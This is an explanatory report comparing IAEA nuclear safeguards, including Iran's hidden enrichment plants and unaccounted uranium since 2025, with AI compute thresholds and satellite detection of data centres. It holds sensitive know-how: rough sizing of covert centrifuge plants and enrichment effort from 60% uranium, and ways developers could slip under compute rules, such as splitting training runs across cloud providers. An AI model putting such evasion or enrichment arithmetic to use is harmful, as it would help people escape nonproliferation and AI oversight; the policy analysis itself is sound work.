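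The IAEA evaluates each state as a whole, comparing its declarations with samples, satellite pictures, trade records and published research to find contradictions. Syria, for example, said it had bought a certain material to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents, it was for filtering acid. Baker suggests that such cover stories are hard to keep consistent. A contradiction gives the agency a reason to ask for access, but the government can still refuse.

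### How small a centrifuge plant can be

Iraq's calutrons were a relatively easy target for satellites. Centrifuges need far less space and power, as a rough calculation shows.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to 90% U-235 and leaves waste that is 0.3% U-235. It needs about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 SWU to produce one significant quantity, which is 25 kg of U-235.

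Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does a little under one SWU a year. A plant that made one significant quantity a year would therefore need about 6,000 of them, or about 1,100 newer machines that do five SWU a year. At one square metre per machine, including pipes and aisles, the IR-1 plant would cover about 6,000 square metres, slightly less than a football pitch. The plant with newer machines would cover about 1,100 square metres, or four tennis courts.

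Modern commercial centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. At that rate, 5,400 SWU takes 270,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 31 kilowatts. Even if cruder machines used four times as much electricity, the plant would draw only about 125 kilowatts, less than some large supermarkets use. Gaseous diffusion, the method the United States relied on for most of the Cold War, needs about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the same output would take about 1.5 megawatts.

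Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, but over these floor areas it comes to only 20 to 30 watts per square metre, which is similar to an ordinary office. Someone who examined a thermal image of the roof would have little to go on. (The cluster of 20,000 H100s mentioned earlier would draw at least 200 times as much power as even the inefficient version of this plant.)

The real figures depend on the design, and a working site also needs pumps, cooling, stores and workshops. It may also need to handle the six tonnes of uranium and convert it into gas, which would give inspectors more places to look. But these additions would not make the plant stand out among thousands of other industrial buildings. Purchases of specialised parts, tunnel digging or an informant on the staff are more likely to reveal it.

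### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, about 200 km south of Tehran. The group thought it was a fuel factory. Later that year, independent analysts in Washington concluded from satellite pictures that it was an enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant under construction beside underground halls designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

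The building became public knowledge within a year or two of construction starting in about 2001. But Iran later told the agency that it had begun work on centrifuges in 1985, so the research and first tests had stayed hidden for 17 years.

Many accounts credit the exiles with the discovery, but Baker is more convinced by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis's argument that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Nobody has established where the exiles got their information, so a government may have collected it.

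Building Natanz in secret did not clearly break the rules at the time, which required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran agreed to give notice of new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and that December it began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The IAEA has always maintained that a state cannot make such a change on its own. Meanwhile, Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

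On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the plant, at Fordow, and American officials said they had known about it for years. Baker cites reports that Iran sent its letter only after it learned that Western agencies had found the site. Iran said work had begun in the second half of 2007, but satellite pictures showed construction there by 2006, so the plant stayed out of public view for two to three years, or slightly longer.

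Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. By the calculation above, that many IR-1s would need two years to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, and less time if they started with low-enriched uranium from Natanz. The plant was far too small to fuel a nuclear power station.

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers in 2015 addressed the danger of hidden plants more directly. Inspectors had previously counted mainly uranium. Under the deal, they also monitored Iran's uranium mines and mills and the places where it made and stored centrifuges, so a hidden plant would have needed centrifuges from a hidden factory. Iran also had to seek approval through a UN channel for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. These measures are the part of nuclear verification that most resembles a chip registry, because inspectors tracked the machines as well as what they produced.

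In February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops and Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Since then, the IAEA has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

### Tips from national intelligence agencies

The IAEA has no spies and says little about what governments tell it. In an appendix to his study, Baker tries to establish how much the agency depends on their information. He finds four states where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq is a separate case because inspectors there were using exceptional powers the Security Council had given them. None of the four investigations began mainly from evidence the agency had gathered through its normal procedures.

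Baker also cites several experts who agree that intelligence agencies play the leading part, and he found none who disagreed. He explains that governments can recruit informants, intercept messages and track equipment purchases, and that for decades their satellites took much sharper pictures than any the IAEA could buy.

Four cases are a small sample, and they include only programmes that were eventually found. Almost all the evidence comes from states that were not applying the Additional Protocol at the time. Baker reports no known major failure where the protocol is in force. This is encouraging, but few states that have accepted the protocol are known to have attempted a serious violation, and an undiscovered plant would not appear in the record.

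Intelligence agencies have also missed a real nuclear programme and reported one that did not exist. Baker quotes a 1983 IAEA publication as saying that some country's intelligence service would probably detect the construction of any significant undeclared plant. Iraq's secret programme was then about a year old, and it stayed hidden for another eight. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and searches after the invasion found no revived programme.

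A government can also decide when to share what it knows, as the United States did over Fordow, or act without telling the inspectors. Israel bombed the Syrian building in September 2007, and the IAEA received intelligence about it only the following year, after Syria had cleared the site.

Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore depend on each other. A tip narrows the search to one building, and a swipe sample can show whether the tip was right. In 2018 Israel's prime minister named a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The IAEA still lists undeclared material and activities in Iran as unresolved.

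### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran now presents a different problem, because inspectors have lost track of material they had already measured. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's statements and the plants' operating records.

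At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, likewise said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them (WDEF, *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*).

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and inspections stopped that day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors. By late February 2026 they had returned to every undamaged site except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not returned to any of the damaged sites, which had held the enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February,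 and inspections stopped once more.

The agency describes the result as a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Before the strikes, inspectors knew what was in each container and could confirm that nobody had moved it. If they return, they will have to find the containers, measure the contents again and establish what happened in the meantime. A missing container could be buried under rubble or hidden somewhere else.

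The stock is easy to move. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges process as a gas but which is solid at room temperature. The whole stock would weigh about 650 kg and take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. It has to be divided among small containers, because that much HEU in one place could start a chain reaction, but a few lorries could carry them all.

Most outside observers think the uranium survived. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* calls this likely. In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA has bought commercial satellite images that show vehicles regularly passing the entrance to the tunnels there, but it cannot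 tell from them what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying.

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant, its fourth, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

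The June 2025 strikes severely damaged the plants that inspectors knew about. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left those plants with no visible way to make weapons-grade uranium (Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025)). In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But nobody outside Iran has been able to count its spare centrifuges since 2021.

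A small number of centrifuges would be enough, because most of the work of enrichment is already done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Making one significant quantity at 90% from this stock would take only about 60 SWU if Iran left 20% U-235 in the waste, which is just over 1% of the effort needed to make it from natural uranium. A group of 170 IR-1 centrifuges could do it in about five months, and 170 newer machines in about a month. Either group would fit on a tennis court. These times assume that the machines run perfectly and are already connected correctly, so in practice Iran would probably need longer.

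By late 2026 the position had hardly changed. The agency's report of 13 November said it could not conclude that none of Iran's declared material had been diverted. The agency also did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station in the previous three months. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the next board meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

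The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi declined to comment on the reward but said the best and most credible information comes from inspectors who can use their legal powers (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية*). His agency's history only partly supports this claim. Inspectors gave the most reliable figures for the uranium stock while they had access, but outsiders had usually led them to the plants Iran had not declared.

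Iran argues that it cannot be expected to accept normal inspections while under threat of attack. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that the agency probably wanted to visit the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran has obvious reasons to avoid inspections whether or not it believes this, but the bombing has made its argument harder to dismiss. In 2023, Baker considered whether states would reveal the locations of their AI data centres to a treaty body, and was encouraged that nearly all states had agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites. Two years later, Israel and the United States bombed sites that Iran had disclosed.

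## Compute thresholds and the falling amount of compute needed

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much fissile material is needed to make a weapon. The nearest equivalent in AI is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute or a cluster size above which a rule applies. Several governments have adopted compute thresholds, but none has a comparable basis in physics, because nobody has found an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

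People who want such limits also disagree far more about where to set them than nuclear experts do about the IAEA's figure for plutonium. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The lowest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times more. By comparison, the critics who want the largest cut to the IAEA's plutonium figure would divide it by eight.

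### How governments chose their numbers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then test the model, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it.

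The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the moment, which a handful of companies make at a cost of tens of millions per training run. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. Both thresholds reflect industry practice at the time officials wrote the rules.

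President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The order also covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second if their chips were joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the closest any of these rules came to a threshold for a specific danger. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay sceptical of such rules, accepts the order as a plausible first draft whose basic aim was to get four leading companies talking to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

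California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold with a training cost of $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have raised the amount of compute needed for a model to be covered, without an amendment.

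After the veto the governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), explains that compute is convenient for a regulator because developers can estimate it before the model exists, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. But compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. The group concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter to find the developers who deserve a closer look.

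The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. So far the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms. Experts who had helped to draft the EU's code of practice also asked for one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore their obligations.

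It still depends on the developers' own figures, though. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter in November 2026 asking the EU to build the capacity to verify compute claims.

### How long inspectors would have

A threshold in FLOP becomes a detection time once the number of chips is known. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. For 10,000 H100s:

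10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or HEU within a month. Monthly visits to a site with 10,000 H100s would probably be just frequent enough to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP under way. At a site with 100,000, the owner could start the run after one visit and finish it weeks before the next. At a site with 1,000, inspectors would have most of a year to catch it.

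The comparison makes the AI inspector's position look slightly better than it is. The nuclear goal applies to material that already exists, and a state that diverts it still has to shape it into bomb parts. A training run is closer to enrichment, the stage that makes the material. Developers usually spend weeks or months refining and testing a model after the main run, but they don't have to do this at the same site, and copying the model file takes hours at most.

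A finished training run also leaves no physical trace on the chips. Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment months later by swabbing a wall in a centrifuge hall, but a chip used to train a dangerous model is physically the same as one used to forecast the weather. Inspectors who arrive after the run would have to rely on the owner's records or on tamper-proof meters in the chips, which nobody has built yet.

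Rented chips are easier to watch. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which costs some $17 million at $2.50 an hour, a bill no cloud company would overlook. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. Software can also help tell training from other work, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests across ten network designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

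A developer can also stay below the threshold at each provider by splitting a training run among several. The chips at different sites don't need to work together, because the developer can stop halfway, save the weights and continue with another company. Neither company would see the total compute used unless they shared their records.

### The same ability for less compute each year

Better bomb design has cut the plutonium a weapon needs by less than half, from about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb to about 3.5 kg in an advanced one. The work needed to enrich uranium has changed even less, since producing one significant quantity takes 5,400 separative work units with any centrifuge.

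The number of operations needed to get a given result in AI is falling, whereas the separation work needed to enrich uranium for a weapon is constant. Researchers find better network designs, choose cleaner data and waste less of each training step. Newer chips also do more operations a second, just as better centrifuges do more separation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international ceiling on training compute, acknowledges that any fixed ceiling will become less effective as less compute is needed, and recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly. How quickly they would need to do so depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

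The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023 on standard tests of predicting the next word in a text. They fitted a scaling law with an added term for publication date, to separate gains due to better methods from gains due to bigger runs. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Next-word error is a clean measure, but it does not directly measure the capabilities people worry about.

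In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate closer to the skills that regulators care about. It combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and compared how much compute models from different dates had used to reach the same point. Its central estimate was that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, so the range is too wide to use for planning.

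Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked only at how much compute later developers need to match a benchmark score that some model has already reached. He estimated that they need 16 to 60 times less each year. Catching up is probably the right thing to measure for a regulator who fears that a dangerous ability will spread, because latecomers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's model. But searching for the model that used the least compute at each date also tends to pick out models that their developers have tuned to the test. MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI, enforced largely through chips. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), listed the trend in compute requirements as an open question.

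Compute requirements can't keep falling for long at the top rate in Scher's range. At 60 times a year, they would fall by a factor of 216,000 in three years, which would reduce GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ FLOP to about a twentieth of what GPT-2 took in 2019. An example allows a rough check on the lower figures. Hyperdimensional reports that 18 months after GPT-4's release, some models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta used some 15 trillion tokens for a Llama 3 model of that size, which gives 7×10²³ FLOP, or 28 times less than GPT-4. A 28-fold drop over 18 months is a factor of about 9 a year. The small models surely matched GPT-4 on some tests and not on others, so the true rate for equal ability was lower.

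There is also evidence that small developers gain less than these averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains in small experiments but could account for only a small part of them. Most of the improvement appeared only at large scale. Someone with a hundred hidden chips may therefore not get the full benefit of methods that work for a company with a hundred thousand.

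With that caution, here is what happens to an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today:

| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 100 H100s | Years until the need falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4×10²³ | 107 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 5×10²² | 13 days | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 2×10²¹ | 17 hours | 1.7 |

At the start, a hundred H100s would have needed eight years. A hundred H100s fill 13 ordinary servers.

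Meanwhile, the largest runs keep growing. Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute, which is a factor of 64 over three years. If the frontier began at 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold meant to single out the leaders would have to rise to about 6×10²⁶ over that period, while one meant to cover the original ability would have to fall to 4×10²³, even at the slowest of the three rates. The two thresholds would then be about 1,700 times apart, so a regulator who began with a single number would have to decide which of the two purposes it should serve.

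Hyperdimensional's main argument against compute thresholds is that a fixed threshold catches more small firms as computing gets cheaper, while a rising one misses small models that can do what large ones used to. The pressure in Brussels to raise the threshold makes sense if the purpose is to track the leading developers. Raising it would be wrong for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from having a particular capability, which is one reason a draft agreement that Scher co-wrote starts monitoring at 10²² FLOP.

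*The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold stay harmless. Falling compute requirements undermine both conditions. A government can respond by lowering the size of cluster that owners may run unmonitored, but then it has to inspect many more owners, most of whom are doing nothing that concerns it.

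### What a total of training FLOP leaves out

Even an accurate compute total can be a poor guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of a regulatory measure that went wrong. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers now follow it with much more reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. OpenAI used this method to train its o1 models of 2024 to reason at length before answering. In Hyperdimensional's view, neither of the first two would have been large enough to be covered by SB 1047, a bill written for exactly that generation of models.

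Lawmakers can fix this by defining broadly what counts. The preamble to the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, counts all computing meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Measuring this computing from outside is harder, because much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which looks like a model answering its users to someone monitoring the data centre.

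None of these rules covers compute used after a model's release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the thresholds in the EU, the revoked American order and the British code of practice, and found that none of them covered inference. More inference can substitute for training. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and someone can check each answer, as a hacker can check whether a break-in worked. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 92% for 50 attempts. Repeated attempts don't help if the model never succeeds or if nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

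Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. If that is about right, a developer could stay far below every threshold now in force. But the extra reasoning or attempts require computing each time the model is used, so using it on a large scale takes a lot of chips. Inference therefore weakens rules about training runs more than it weakens a chip registry, which would list those chips whatever they were used for.

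Governments have few tools for the inference stage. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it, fifteen of which use technology that companies already sell. He judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is another gap. The small model gains much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. The preamble counts the compute used to produce the answers but does not mention the far greater amount used to train the large model, which may belong to someone else.

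Anyone who downloads a model's released weights can use it without any training compute. The AI Act holds the original developer of such a model to the duties for systemic risk. But according to the European Commission, those who modify the model become responsible for the result only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, or 96 days on 1,000 H100s. Removing a model's safety training takes far less.

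### Whether it is enough to catch the frontier

Defenders of thresholds reply that a regulator needs to catch only the first capable models, not every one. They expect new dangers to appear first in the largest models, which will keep needing enormous amounts of compute even as methods become more efficient, because leading developers use any compute they save to build better models. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out such large training runs, each once or twice a year, so a high threshold affects almost no one else.

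This is a good defence of the laws now in force. On this view, the threshold alerts a government to something new some time before other developers can match it. The last column of the table above gives an idea of how long that takes. If the leader needed 10²⁶ FLOP, developers with a hundredth of that would catch up after about four years at the slowest rate and under two at the fastest, or sooner if someone leaks or publishes the weights.

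Whether the delay is long enough depends on the danger. The European Commission expects society to adapt to increasingly advanced models, which may be why it accepts that the models it regulates will change over time. Adaptation is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair weak points in their software before most attackers have it. It is much less plausible for help with making a pathogen, because vaccines and better ventilation take years. Nuclear safeguards make no allowance for adaptation, and the IAEA counts plutonium as carefully now as it did when only a handful of states could make a bomb.

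*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes testing what models can do and using the results to adjust the compute threshold over time, which is one way to cover models behind the frontier. This would work well for models whose developers cooperate. But justifying a lower threshold would require testing a dangerous model below the current threshold, and its developer has no duty to tell a regulator that it exists.

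## Finding large AI data centres from outside

Belfield's claim that nobody can hide a large cluster rests mostly on the electricity it uses. Chips turn nearly all of their power into heat, which the owner has to release outside the building.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. Servers, network switches and cooling roughly double that, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, bringing the total to about 140 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate about 150 megawatts in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Either total is more than a thousand times the power used by the small centrifuge plant in the earlier calculation, which makes enough HEU for one bomb a year and draws 125 kilowatts even with inefficient machines.

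Analysts trying to find a large AI data centre look first for its cooling equipment, which matters more than the size of the building. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, estimates that 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts would fit into about 2,000 square metres, a third of the area of the plant with Iran's first-generation centrifuges. But the chips would draw 5,000 watts per square metre, compared with 20 to 30 in the centrifuge plant, and ordinary buildings don't need cooling on that scale.

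### Cooling units, generators, permits and staff

Epoch AI tracks AI data centres using public sources and commercial satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three kinds of equipment that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units stand on the roof or beside the building, and from above they look like boxes with fans on top. Backup diesel generators stand in rows along the walls. Nearly every site also has a substation, because even owners who start with their own gas turbines usually connect to the grid later.

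Analysts can also estimate fairly well how much computing equipment a site can support from its cooling units. They count and measure the fans, use manufacturers' data to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and convert the total into electrical power. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit works out to a similar capacity, about 212 megawatts.

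Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Epoch once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook condensers for cooling towers. An inspector could still tolerate an error of a factor of 1.4, since the compute limits in proposed treaties differ by a factor of a thousand.

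Permits give details that satellite images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which pollute the air. The application often lists the number and power of the generators, the address, the number of buildings and the owner's name, and many local governments publish it online. In other countries there may be no public file. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check for future AI agreements.

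Large AI data centres take long enough to build that outsiders have plenty of time to notice them. Sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, including projections for unfinished sites. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show the land being cleared. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only three days on 100,000 H100s, so inspectors are far more likely to detect the construction than the run.

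A large cluster also needs people on site. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and Teague and colleagues report that training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would be interrupted every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as unplugging a network connector and cleaning it.

Technicians, suppliers and researchers could reveal a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft agreement that Scher co-wrote, would use interviews and whistleblower programmes to get information from them. According to the draft, whistleblowers are likely to come forward because states would probably sign such an agreement only if concern about AI were widespread.

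Iraq's calutron programme is a reason to be less confident. It had thousands of staff, but the defector who described it came forward only after Iraq had lost a war.

### Epoch AI's catalogue

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

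The largest data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment and the processing speed of 1.475 million H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, was second in power, with 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was second in processing speed, with the equivalent of just over a million H100s.

Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. *How to Catch a GPU*, from July, gives a share of 15% of 20.2 million chips, but that percentage is out of date. It comes from the catalogue's launch in November 2025, when Epoch AI covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered.

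The 20.2 million figure is also almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. An inspector counting physical chips would get a different number, because one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

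Most of the missing 55% is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, has focused on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that it is missing many sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. A government with its own satellites and access to electricity records could surely find more.

However, the 45% figure does not measure how often analysts could find data centres whose owners want to hide them, because Epoch AI's analysts usually start with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, they learned from the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and then searched pictures of the county until they found buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft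 data centres while looking for one of Meta's buildings in a business park.

Coverage of China is thin. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows that only three of the 86 sites then in the catalogue were in China. But analysts can follow a Chinese site closely once they know about it, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows for a campus in Inner Mongolia.

Builders began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023. Analysts could tell that the first building was running by June 2025 because its turning fans left coloured streaks in a satellite picture. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above some of its cooling towers, and in May cars were parked outside a second working building. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of Colossus 2. Another part of the campus has too little cooling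 for AI work, which shows that satellite pictures can sometimes distinguish AI buildings from ordinary data centres.

Huawei was not trying to hide the construction. It began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion of a later building.

### How small a site satellites can find

The best public evidence on small sites comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the program wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

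Their explanation for the limit is convincing, because cooling equipment changes with size:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has no unusual equipment, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. A cluster of 100 also draws about as much power as the small centrifuge plant, so inspectors would find the two about equally hard to spot from their electricity use.

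Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace to them. Electricity records can provide separate evidence if the power company cooperates. Data centres use a steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock.

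The number of candidates grows quickly as the search moves to smaller sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 100 kilowatts at 10,000 to 30,000. At 100 kilowatts, inspectors would also have to rule out supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

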